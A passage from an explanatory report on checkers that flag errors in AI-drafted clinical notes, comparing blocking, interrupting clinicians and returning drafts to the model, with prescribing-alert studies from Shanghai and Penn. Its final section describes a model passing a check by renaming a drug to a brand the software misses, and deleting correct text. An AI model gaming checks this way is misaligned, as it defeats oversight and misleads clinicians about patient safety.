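| 14.7 | 100% | 95% | 15 | 49 | 23% |
| 14.7 | 80% | 99% | 12 | 10 | 54% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% | 4 | 50 | 7% |

Catching every error barely raises the share of flags that are right, because most flags fall on correct sentences, which far outnumber the wrong ones. Reducing false flags raises that share far more. As language models improve, the same checker becomes more annoying, because it raises about as many false flags but has fewer errors to find (last row).

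Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged about 29 sentences. At the rates in the first row, a clinician would see nearly two flags per note, but only about one flag for a real error every three notes. Clinicians could easily develop the same habit as the prescribers in Alabama.

One remedy is to check fewer things. A checker that compares only drug orders with recorded allergies skips most sentences, so it can't flag them wrongly. It would miss most kinds of error, but clinicians might take its flags more seriously. Its designers would still have to deal with class matches and old allergy entries, which caused many of the overridden alerts in Alabama.

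### Choosing a response to a flag

The harm from a false flag depends on what the software does with it. The table compares three possible responses.

| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| block the text or order | the error goes no further | a patient may wait for a drug they need |
| interrupt the clinician | the clinician can correct the error | the clinician loses time and may learn to ignore flags |
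| return the draft to the model | the model may correct the error before anyone reads it | the model may change or delete a true statement |

#### Blocking

Blocks are very effective at stopping prescriptions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai whose software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. It responded in one of three ways, depending on the rule:

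| Response | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
| reminder | nothing | 0.99% |
| warning | revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| mandatory block | revise the prescription | 96.9% |

The hospital didn't assign these responses at random, so some of the difference may come from the rules. Stopping a prescription also isn't always right. Pharmacists reviewed 1,089 prescriptions that doctors wanted to issue despite a warning and approved 868, all of which would have been stopped if the software had blocked every prescription in the group.

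One rule can also have a large effect. In April 2024, pharmacists at the hospital changed the dose rule for a nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the spray's dose, and in May it flagged 3,022. If the software had blocked these prescriptions instead of flagging them, an error in the new rule could have affected thousands of children within weeks.

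A randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania showed that blocking a prescription can delay treatment. The trial tested what Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls a "nearly hard stop" on nearly 2,000 clinicians. It applied to the anticoagulant warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. The software blocked the second drug unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient procedure to confirm that the patient needed both. The researchers got the response they wanted for 57.2% of alerts among clinicians with the block, compared with 13.5% among those who received the usual call from a pharmacist.

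The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the group with the block did not receive one of the drugs when they needed it, though none were harmed. The drug interaction was real and well known, so even a correct rule can be dangerous to enforce without an easy exception.

Blocking a draft is usually less risky than blocking an order, because the clinician can still write the note or order the drug by hand. The risk grows if clinicians depend on the draft, for example if a patient can't leave the hospital until the discharge summary is ready. A hospital could block only errors that have no legitimate exception and that it can detect from reliable data, such as injecting vincristine into the spinal fluid.

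#### Interrupting the clinician

An interruption leaves the decision with someone who may know things that aren't in the record. This suits the dental patient, whose penicillin allergy is unconfirmed. But the override studies show that each unnecessary flag makes the next one easier to dismiss.

Hospitals limit this by ranking alerts. In Leuven, prescribers must enter a reason and a password only for the most severe interactions, while the least severe appear in a bar they can consult. Erlangen shows some alerts only when someone clicks a button. A checker could likewise interrupt for a dangerous drug but only highlight an unsupported detail. Quiet warnings may go unread, though. Bell and colleagues found no randomized trials of purely passive alerts.

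#### Returning the draft to the model

Prescribing alerts offer no direct precedent for sending a flag back to a language model, because a person writes the order. Revision by the model takes none of the clinician's time, and false flags don't cause alert fatigue in a model. But a model that acts on every flag may damage correct text. In the first row of the calculation, it could correct at most 12 sentences while changing 49 that were already right. If it deleted those 49, the draft would omit correct information, and a checker that tests only the draft's claims can't detect omissions.

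The model may also change the plan so that it passes the check without becoming safer. For example, if it replaces "amoxicillin" with a brand name that the linking software doesn't recognize, the flag disappears, but the patient would still get the same drug. Abdullah and colleagues' experiment with retries also showed that repeated attempts don't always succeed.

A successful revision can also hide useful information. If the model changes amoxicillin to azithromycin, the dental patient avoids the immediate danger, but the clinician may never notice that the allergy is unconfirmed. If the record is wrong, the model may replace a correct statement in the draft with the record's mistake. The software should keep the original sentence and the reason for the flag, and show both to the clinician whenever the revision changes a drug, a diagnosis or an allergy. This brings back some interruptions,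 but only for changes that could affect treatment.
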